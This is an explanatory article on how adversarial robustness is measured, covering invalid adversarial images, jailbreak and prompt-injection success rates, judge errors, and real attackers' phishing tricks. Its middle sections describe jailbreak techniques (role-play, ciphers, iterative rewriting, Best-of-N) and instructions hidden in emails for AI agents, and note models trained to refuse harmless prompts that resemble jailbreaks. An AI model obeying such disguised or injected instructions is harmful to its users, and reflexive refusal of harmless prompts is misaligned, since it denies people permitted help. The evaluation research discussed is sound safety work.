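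Another option is to keep the budget and have people remove the invalid images. Muthukumar and colleagues exclude these images by definition, counting a change as adversarial only if the true label stays the same. Someone still has to check the labels, and the checks do not carry over well to other models, because an attack makes different images for each. Checking only a sample would take less work. About 28 per cent of the images that fooled Bartoldson's network were invalid, and checking a random 200 of those images would usually estimate that share to within about six percentage points.

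Some researchers already run such checks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested six people on pictures covered with geometric patterns, and they were right more than 93 per cent of the time at every difficulty level. This is good evidence that the patterns did not change the right answer. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a procedure for larger human studies, but it tests whether people notice that an image has been altered. People may notice an alteration and still give the original label, so a study of invalid images should also collect labels. To find invariance failures, researchers must also show raters altered images on which the classifier kept its answer.

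Training can reduce invariance failures. In the example with two numbers, varying the second at random during training would force the classifier to use the first. Tramèr and colleagues tried something similar by rotating and shifting digits during adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

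In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) instead trained a digit classifier on both kinds of altered image. Each robustness figure below comes from 100 images, and the last column uses digits that people altered by hand.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under an ordinary attack (%) | Accuracy on digits altered to change the answer (%) |
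|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9 | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial | 96.2 | 88.9 | 57.9 |
| Both kinds at once | 96.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |

Training on both kinds is a compromise, since it is not the best in either of the last two columns. It also depends on human labels, which ten people provided for the 500 training images whose meaning might have changed. When Rauter and colleagues further trained the ordinary network using the labels that the image-making program assigned, its clean accuracy fell to 7.9 per cent.

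Perceptual distances are meant to match human judgement more closely than the norms do. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which gives identical images a score of 1, is a common choice, but Sharif and colleagues found that it can rate different images as similar and similar images as different. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of those pictures scored only 0.77 against a noisy copy of itself. A picture of a horse scored 0.36 against a slightly rotated and shifted copy. Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020), in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, suggest using an image's matrix rank, which falls as the image loses fine detail. Rank describes one family of changes well, but they did not test it on changes that alter the right answer. Distances that a network learns from human judgements may do better, although attackers can fool those too, as they did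 with DreamSim.

Evaluators can also specify changes known to preserve the label instead of using a general distance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses models of natural variation, such as different amounts of snow in a street scene or background colours behind a digit. A snowstorm may change nearly every pixel, but a stop sign is still a stop sign unless the snow covers it. This makes the scoring more reliable for the chosen changes, but it does not measure robustness to attackers who use other changes.

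## What does attack success rate mean for language models, where no distance is bounded?

A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to make a language model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as helping with a violent crime. The attacker may set the request in a story, translate it, encode it or add a string of odd characters. The resulting prompt can be several pages long and share no words with the original request, so researchers report an attack success rate without the limit on distance that they use for images.

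When an attack changes the label a model gives an image, the new label counts as an error because the change to the image was supposedly too small to alter the right answer. Jailbreak evaluations replace this assumption with another, that the disguised prompt makes the same request as the original. If the model should refuse the original, it should refuse the disguised version too, so a harmful reply counts as an error.

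### When is a disguised request still the same request?

The assumption is safest for encodings and translations. Anyone who decodes the prompt gets the original request back.

Rewording is harder, because it can change what the attacker is asking for. Suppose the original request is for a phishing email aimed at a bank's customers. A request for the warning signs of such an email is about the same subject, but the model should answer it. A request for a short story about a fraudster might produce a story with no usable email. A request for a sample email to use in staff training is borderline, since the sample would be equally useful to a fraudster.

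A model that refuses harmless prompts because they resemble a harmful one has an invariance failure, yet its attack success rate looks excellent. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that runs shared tests of AI systems, warns that some developers may train models to reject any prompt that has the marks of a jailbreak, even when its content is harmless.

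Their benchmark avoids part of the problem by scoring the reply instead of the prompt. When an attack disguises a request, the judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether the attack succeeded) reads the reply with the original request as context. A reply with usable instructions for the crime in that request is harmful however the attacker phrased the prompt, so the attack can count as a success even if the disguised prompt is not equivalent to the original request.

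A failed attack doesn't always show that the model resisted. The rewording may have made the request harmless, in which case a harmless reply is correct, or the model may have been unable to read the disguised request. In the MLCommons tests, role-play and template attacks got unsafe replies 35.7 per cent of the time, while encoding tricks and several other types got them between 12.0 and 14.9 per cent of the time. Maple, Yucel and colleagues caution that the low figure for encodings may partly reflect models that failed to decode the prompt. A more capable model could decode it and comply.

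### Goals met, not attacks that worked

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that attack success rate for jailbreaks is usually the share of *goals* that the attacker achieves, not the share of individual attacks that succeed. A goal is one original request, such as a request for a phishing website. The attacker may try each goal many times, and many studies count the goal as met if any try works. The number of tries allowed per goal is the *attempt budget*.

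The budget matters because the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a request with a 1 per cent chance of success per try, the formula gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success (%) |
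|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 392 | 98.1 |

The last row comes from a real comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation varies the settings for random word choice, while the other attack adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Its designers tested both, reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for the other attack, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

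Generation Exploitation drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and a scoring model chose the one that looked most harmful to send to the judge. The rival attack optimised its string for 500 steps but then got only one reply per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. If the rival had a 31 per cent chance of success on every try for every request, six tries per request would have raised its success rate to 89 per cent. Real chances vary between requests, but the example illustrates why the two attacks' reported success rates are weak evidence of which is better. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that the rival produced during optimisation.

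Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods to a model without altering them. The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest in that study, and it received each request 50 times. They set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to a high 2.0. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier study scored 88 per cent on this model with about the same number of tries, and most of the others scored below 60 per cent. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not reliable. But a new attack that gets many tries should at least do better than repeating the unaltered request.

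### Why the average chance is not enough

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k converts a single-try success rate p into a rate for k tries only if every request has the same chance of success. Suppose the average chance is 20 per cent. If every request has that chance, 49 tries will succeed on practically all of them. But if a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, 49 tries will succeed on 20 per cent, the same as one try.

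Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature can shift a model from something like the second case towards the first. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The single-try rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, but more went from almost no chance to a small one, which can add up to a large chance over 49 tries.

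Developers' own figures, from tests of *indirect prompt injection*, show the same pattern. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this as an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, document or other outside material that an AI agent processes. Here too, the hidden text should not change what the agent does, because the user's request has not changed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a safety report released with the model in November 2025, includes a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The last column shows the formula's prediction if every goal had a 4.7 per cent chance of success per attempt.

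| Attempts | Reported success rate (%) | Prediction from the one-attempt rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 63 | 99.2 |

The prediction is roughly right at ten attempts and far too high at 100. Some goals must be much harder than others, or repeated attempts must tend to fail together. Anyone who wants to know the rate at 100 attempts therefore has to measure it.

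Later system cards use different tests. Anthropic replaced the Gray Swan benchmark because its models had nearly saturated it, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was 0.2 per cent with one attempt and 2.0 per cent with 15. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model on this benchmark when it came out in September, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

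The rates of 5.5 and 2.0 per cent can be compared fairly because the test and the number of attempts were the same. The 33.6 per cent for Opus 4.5 cannot be fairly compared with the 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, because the attacks, scenarios and number of attempts all differ. A rate measured at 15 attempts also does not show how often a persistent attacker could succeed with 100.

Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack worked in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200. Additional safeguards lowered the second figure to 57.1 per cent. A single success rate for the model would omit these differences between tasks, numbers of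 attempts and safeguards.

Attack success rate can be a share of attempts rather than of goals, even when the attacker gets many attempts at each goal. In tests of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but calculated the success rate as a share of all attacks. It reports 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 per cent with improved safeguards. Suppose there were ten environments and 80 of the 1,000 attempts succeeded. The rate would be 8 per cent whether the attacker broke into every environment eight times or into one environment 80 times. Counted by environment, the rate would be 100 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second.

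### Best, average and combined rates

Most jailbreaks come in many versions, and papers often report only one or a few. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested two attacks on the same 100 harmful requests. In the first, PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after seeing the target's replies. They tested nine versions of PAIR, combining three sets of instructions for the rewriting model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting. The second attack encodes the request in a cipher, and they tested 36 versions of it.

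| Attack and target model | Best version (%) | Mean of all versions (%) | Requests that at least one version broke (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 69 | 39.7 | 88 |
| Rewriting, Qwen3-0.6B | 75 | 51.6 | 93 |
| Cipher, Mistral-7B | 81 | 15.9 | 100 |
| Cipher, Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 85 |
| Cipher, Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 2.7 | 43 |

A paper that reported only the best version of the cipher attack on Mistral-7B would give a rate five times the average. It would also miss 19 requests that other versions broke. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose reporting two additional measures. One is the last column, which they call *union coverage*. The other is the *variant sensitivity measure*:

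VSM = (best rate − mean rate) ÷ best rate

For the rewriting attack on Mistral-7B, this is (69 − 39.7) ÷ 69 = 0.425. The value is near 0 when the best version is typical and near 1 when it is exceptional.

Both measures have weaknesses. The mean depends on which versions the researchers include, so adding a dozen ineffective ones would lower it. Union coverage gives the attacker more tries. The best cipher version had one try per request, while all the versions together had 36. Repeating the best version 36 times might also have broken many more requests, so researchers would need to make that comparison to show that the versions expose different weaknesses.

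In the cipher attack on Mistral-7B, one setting fixes how many of the alphabet's 26 letters stay unchanged. The most successful version left all 26 unchanged, so the request was not disguised, although the prompt around it still presented a cipher. The six versions that changed no letters had an average attack success rate of 65.7 per cent, compared with 6.0 per cent for the 30 that changed some. Most of the measured success may have come from a model that would answer the plain requests anyway.

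### Errors by the judge

A program can check whether an image classifier's label is correct. With a language model, someone has to decide whether a reply is harmful, and studies define harmful differently. Some count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful. Others require a real attempt to answer, or an answer that achieves the harmful goal. In the MLCommons benchmark, a reply to most kinds of request is unsafe if it treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives specific, usable help with it, so a reply that condemns a crime can still be unsafe because it explains how to commit it.

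Most studies use an automated judge because people can't read tens of thousands of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors affect the result when each request gets one try:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

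In their example, attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's replies. But it makes different kinds of mistakes:

| | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

For system B, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. B therefore looks considerably less safe than A, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. The judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its error rates separately for each system and attack. They cite a case in which judges often mistook one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made this mistake with other models.

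An evaluator who knows both error rates can calculate α = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR). For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.5.

The more attempts an attack is allowed, the more likely it is that a judge's false positive will count as a success. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. If an attack draws 10,000 harmless replies to a request, the chance that the judge flags at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. The attack would appear to succeed on nearly every request without getting a harmful answer.

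### How often do automated judges get it wrong?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 replies from four open models to plain requests and four attacks. An automated judge had flagged all of these replies as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22 per cent) as harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.) The raters looked for willingness to comply, so even faulty instructions could count as harmful.

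The researchers then ran four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Combining the judges did not solve this, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

Schwinn and colleagues correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. Suppose one attack has a reported rate of 90 per cent and a precision of 30 per cent, and another has a reported rate of 60 per cent and a precision of 70 per cent. The corrected rates are 27 and 42 per cent, so the order reverses. In their main example, Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts, had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected one.

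The study behind the coin-flip result left out every reply that the first judge labelled safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The result therefore applies to the difficult replies that determine a success rate, and does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all replies. The correction can only lower a rate, because it removes false alarms but cannot add harmful replies that the first judge labelled safe.

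Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before declaring success. If each reply has an independent 22 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful rises to 71 per cent with five replies and 92 per cent with ten. Judges may repeat the same mistake on similar replies, though, so the real improvement could be smaller.

Security tools have the same problem. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a popular program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. Most of Garak's built-in judges are rules that look for certain words or patterns. The study had a language model judge the same replies to the same attacks. Garak's judges and the language model disagreed on more than 5 per cent of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in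 six.

To see which judge was right, Erez and colleagues used a third language model as a referee. It agreed with a human annotator on 93 per cent of 200 sampled replies. Across the 22 categories, the built-in judges matched the referee 72 per cent of the time and the language-model judge 89 per cent. For attacks that ask for malicious software, the figures were 20.7 and 95.3 per cent respectively. But the built-in judges were more accurate in four categories, so the best choice depends on the attack.

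They also give margins of error of up to 33 percentage points either way for some success rates. Each margin is the share of replies on which the language-model judge and the referee disagreed. A rate would be wrong by the full margin only if all the disagreements went in the same direction, so the typical error is probably smaller.

### Would the attack succeed again?

A judge that is a language model may also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured the effect with four attacks, five open models and two judges. They counted a prompt as successful only if the judge gave a verdict of "harmful" ten times out of ten, rather than just once. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points; PAIR's fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The order of the attacks did not change, so in these tests one verdict was enough to rank the attacks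 but not to give a dependable success rate.

The fall in success rate came entirely from randomness in the judge. With the judge's temperature at zero, one verdict and ten verdicts gave the same success rates. Under the ten-verdict rule, a multi-turn attack called Crescendo had a success rate of 86 per cent at temperature zero and 32 per cent at temperature 1.

Part of that drop reflects how strict the rule is. If a judge flags a clearly harmful reply 90 per cent of the time, the chance of ten such verdicts in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Setting the judge's temperature to zero is simpler and makes the measurement repeatable, but the judge may still make the same mistake every time.

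Setting the temperature to zero may not remove all randomness from commercial models either. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 ordinary prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's replies were identical 98.5 per cent of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's were identical only 58.5 per cent of the time.

When an attack is tried several times on the same goal, the goal can be counted as met if any try succeeds, or only if every try does. For a prompt that works half the time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9 per cent, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1 per cent. The first figure is useful for judging the risk from an attacker who needs one harmful answer and can keep asking, while the second is useful for judging whether a prompt will work reliably for other people. If a paper gives a success rate without its counting rule, readers can't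 tell which of the two it reports.

### Was the request harmful to begin with?

A jailbreak can succeed only if the model should have refused the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests used in the study of 17 jailbreaks, all of which were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. One request was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. The original study had reported success rates above 80 per cent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses.

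As with altered images whose correct label has changed, the benchmark counts a reasonable answer as a failure.

Measuring a *baseline rate*, the share of requests that get a harmful reply without any attack, can reveal the problem. In the same study, this rate ranged from 31 to 52 per cent across models and from 80 to 94 per cent in some categories. A high baseline may mean that the model is unsafe or that the requests are harmless, so someone still has to read the requests. If 85 per cent of requests get a harmful reply without an attack, an attack that raises the rate to 90 per cent has added very little.

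The MLCommons benchmark accounts for the baseline in its choice of 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. The researchers first ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 models and kept those that got an unsafe reply from at least two, which gave some evidence that each request could produce harmful content. They then ranked the remaining requests by how many models had replied safely, because an attack can only make a reply unsafe if the model would have replied safely without it. Two people made the final choice.

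Each of eight open models received every request twice over, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreaks, with the same settings and judge. The benchmark reports the rise in the unsafe-reply rate, which it calls the *resilience gap*:

| Kind of harm | Plain requests (%) | Under attack (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
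| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

Under attack, the models gave unsafe replies about hate more often than about violent crimes, but they also often gave unsafe replies about hate without any attack. For violent crimes, the jailbreaks made unsafe replies more than ten times as common. The baseline for violent crimes is only three unsafe replies out of 192, so its exact value is uncertain.

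The rates under attack are percentages of all replies to disguised prompts, so an attacker who could try every jailbreak on a request, or adapt one after each refusal, would probably achieve more than 18.65 per cent of the goals.

Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies when attacked than when asked plainly. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised prompts, or the judge may have failed to understand the replies. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

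Pairing also removes some of the judge's error. If the judge has the same error rates in both conditions, then

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 in both conditions, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 12, still in the right direction. However, replies to jailbreaks are harder to judge than replies to plain requests, so the error rates probably differ between the two conditions, and part of a measured gap may come from the judge's errors.

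The benchmark's own figures show how hard it is to correct for this. On 859 replies that people had labelled, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. At those error rates across the whole benchmark, it would have flagged at least 37.9 per cent of replies, however safe the models were. It flagged only 18.65 per cent of replies to attacks and 11.08 per cent of replies to plain requests. Correcting these figures with the formula for α would give true rates below zero, which is impossible.

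The labelled replies must therefore have been harder to judge, on average, than those in the main test. They came from different requests and a larger set of models, and one person labelled most of them. Correcting the success rate requires error rates measured on the same kinds of replies it covers. Maple, Yucel and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise, and plan a larger set of human labels for the next version.

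## Which real attacks do these metrics leave out?

For images, attack success rate and distortion measure attacks in which the attacker starts from a given picture and has to keep the altered copy close to it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found these rules in more than fifty papers on defences, many of which presented small changes as a security threat. They found no convincing case of a real attacker who would have to make unnoticeable changes.

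### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit. The table runs from the most restricted to the least.

| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | No convincing case, though papers often cite a subtly altered stop sign |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture so that copyright software does not recognise it |
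| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Someone banned from a building wears a disguise to get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch for suspicious behaviour |
| Any input that carries the required content | A spammer words an advert in whatever way gets it through the filter |
| Any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

A pirate streaming a match can change the video a lot, because viewers who want to see the match will put up with a visible border. A spammer can write each message from scratch, so there is no original to measure distortion against.

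A change that is hard to see can still help an attacker, who may be able to deny it or use it for longer before anyone notices. But if an invisible change does not work, the attacker can try a visible one. In the stop-sign example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss the sign could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also blows signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

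Even an attacker who wants a subtle change doesn't have to keep the measured distortion small. Sharif and colleagues describe slight rotations and shifts that hardly alter how a picture looks. These changed at least 3,010 of the picture's 3,072 pixel values and gave an L-infinity distance of at least 0.87, almost 28 times the usual budget of 8/255.

### Attacks that change nothing

An attacker who can choose the input may not need to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a *test set attack*, in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. Many defences make this easier because they lower clean accuracy. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 6.32 per cent of unaltered images, so an attacker would need to submit about 16 on average to find a mistake. The best standard classifier misclassifies 0.5 per cent, so the attacker would need about 200.

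Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much ordinary errors matter for security. He argued that it also matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. He suggested choosing a model according to how often it is likely to face an attacker. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, then

expected accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

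The ordinary classifier has 99.5 per cent clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy, while the top RobustBench network has 93.68 per cent clean accuracy and 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. The defended network therefore has higher expected accuracy only if more than about 7.3 per cent of inputs are attacked. Gilmer and colleagues reprint a similar comparison of other models, in which the threshold was 7.1 per cent. Both calculations assume that attackers make only small changes. If attackers submit unaltered pictures instead, the ordinary classifier is better no matter how common the attacks are.

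### Robustness to one change may not protect against another

Gilmer and colleagues tested a well-known classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its L-infinity budget of 0.3. When they changed only pixels away from the pen strokes, people could still read the digits, but the classifier's robust accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle. This attack used no information about the model's design or training and found an error after a median of six tries.

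Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured how well protection against one type of change carries over to others. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, L1 changes of up to 2,000/255, or rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. The L1 limit is enough to turn almost eight colour values from zero to full brightness. A dash means they did not report the combination.

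| Trained against | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under L-infinity attack (%) | Accuracy under L1 attack (%) | Accuracy under rotation and shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| L-infinity | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| L1 | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotation and shift | 94.9 | 0.0 | – | 82.5 |

The network trained to resist L-infinity perturbations would look fairly robust in a standard test, but rotating and shifting the image makes it fail more than 90 per cent of the time.

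Training against more than one type of change helps, but it involves a trade-off. A network trained against both L-infinity changes and rotations kept 65.7 per cent accuracy when the attacker could choose the worse of the two for each image. Without a trade-off it could have reached 71.0 per cent, the lower of the scores that two networks, each trained against one type, reached against that type. On handwritten digits, a network trained against L-infinity, L1 and L2 changes reached only 52.4 per cent, although separate networks had reached at least 71.8 per cent against each type. Gradient masking caused part of this drop.

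Tramèr and Boneh also prove that some tasks make a trade-off unavoidable. In their simplified task, the right answer is +1 or −1. One input number usually equals the answer, and many others are only weakly correlated with it. For example, there could be 10,000 of these weak inputs, each with a mean of 0.02 or −0.02, depending on the answer, and a standard deviation of 1.

- A classifier that uses only the strong clue withstands an L-infinity change of 0.04. But an attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can spend all of it on that number and turn +1 into −1.
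- A classifier that adds up the faint clues gets a typical total of 200 or −200. An L1 change of 2 moves the total by at most 2. An L-infinity change of 0.04 can move every clue at once and shift the total by 400, which turns 200 into −200.

No classifier for this task can have an average error rate below 50 per cent across the two attacks, which is the rate a program would get by always giving the same answer. The proof does not show that the same limit applies to real images, which are more complicated, but trade-offs also appeared in experiments on them.

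Attackers can also combine different kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker split the budget between them, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed noise. This cut the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained against both rotation and noise from 65.7 to 56.0 per cent.

One remedy is to test models on attacks that were not used in their training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a test for ImageNet models, with four new attacks, and found that existing defences gave little protection. A good score on this kind of test is more informative than a good score on the attack used in training, although attackers may still find methods that the test does not include.

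### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate a real company's site to steal passwords or other information.

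In July 2022 the detector gave about 9,000 pages scores close to its decision boundary, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Researchers examined 100 evasive pages and tried to work out what the attackers had done. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the logo on 13. Some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires a gradient, and phishers have used them for decades.

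The evidence is limited because only the attackers know why they made each change, and a different feature of the page may have confused the detector. The sample also came from pages with borderline scores, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confident a page was safe. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2025) reports similar tricks in a much larger collection. Ji, Lee and colleagues ran phishing detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Attackers had removed logos, changed their colours or written "facebook" in capitals. Many detectors performed much worse on this collection than on the selected datasets in their original papers. A detector called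 PhishZoo caught 78 per cent of phishing pages, but it also flagged 93 per cent of legitimate ones.

A model can also score badly against attacks that nobody can carry out in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues this about systems that detect intruders in network traffic. Outsiders normally cannot see the model's gradients or send it test queries, and they cannot freely change one feature of the traffic because the features depend on one another. A high success rate for a gradient attack on such a system may therefore greatly overstate the danger. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals, and academics carried out others without malicious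 intent.

Lack of access to a model only partly protects it, however. Ji and colleagues also used full access to a model to optimise changes to logos, and these changes fooled other detectors too. An attacker could therefore prepare an attack on a public model and use it against a private one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could also replace gradients with random trial and error, keeping whichever changes work best.

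### Fooling the model is only part of the attack

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then fool a person. Yuan and colleagues altered phishing pages in four ways that evaded a detector they had built, then showed the altered pages to people along with legitimate ones. Three of the four alterations fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing pages did. The fourth, adding typing errors, fooled them less often. People recognised 83 to 87 per cent of the pages with typing errors as phishing, compared with 46 to 57 per cent of those with a new background image. The new background changed the page's appearance far more, so the size of the visible change was a poor guide to whether people would be fooled.

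The model is also often only one of several defences. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the upper layers could block most attacks before they reached the deep-learning models at the bottom. The success rate against one model can therefore be much higher than against the whole system.

### Which successes do the most harm?

Attack success rate gives every success the same weight. To estimate the damage, an evaluator also needs the number of attempts and the harm that each success causes:

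expected loss = Σ (number of attempts × success rate × harm per success), summed over the kinds of attack

Suppose a company receives 90 unwanted adverts and 10 fake invoices. Each advert that gets through costs the company £1 in wasted time, and each invoice that gets through costs it £5,000.

| Filter | Adverts let through | Invoices let through | Attack success rate (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
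| A | 1 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 5 | £20,001 |
| B | 19 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 20 | £5,019 |

The attack success rate against filter A is a quarter of the rate against filter B, but A causes about four times the loss. A full comparison would also count the genuine emails each filter blocks. Gilmer and colleagues note that losing an important email is worse than receiving spam.

Success rates also leave out the attacker's costs. Suppose a successful scam brings in £100. An optimised message that works 90 per cent of the time but costs £200 to prepare loses an average of £110 per attempt. A crude message that works 2 per cent of the time and costs 10p makes an average of £1.90. A criminal would choose the crude message and send it many times. Input distortion does not measure cost either, since putting a bag over a stop sign changes almost every pixel of the sign and costs very little.

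Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries to the model, but this ignores the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted people's time.

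### Why researchers still test small changes

Robustness to small changes was useful to researchers before anyone treated it as a security measure. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the group that introduced the standard test in 2014 meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because researchers could reuse the original labels if the changes were small. The group hoped that a solution would also help with other kinds of change, but the best defences have mostly worked only on the changes used in training.

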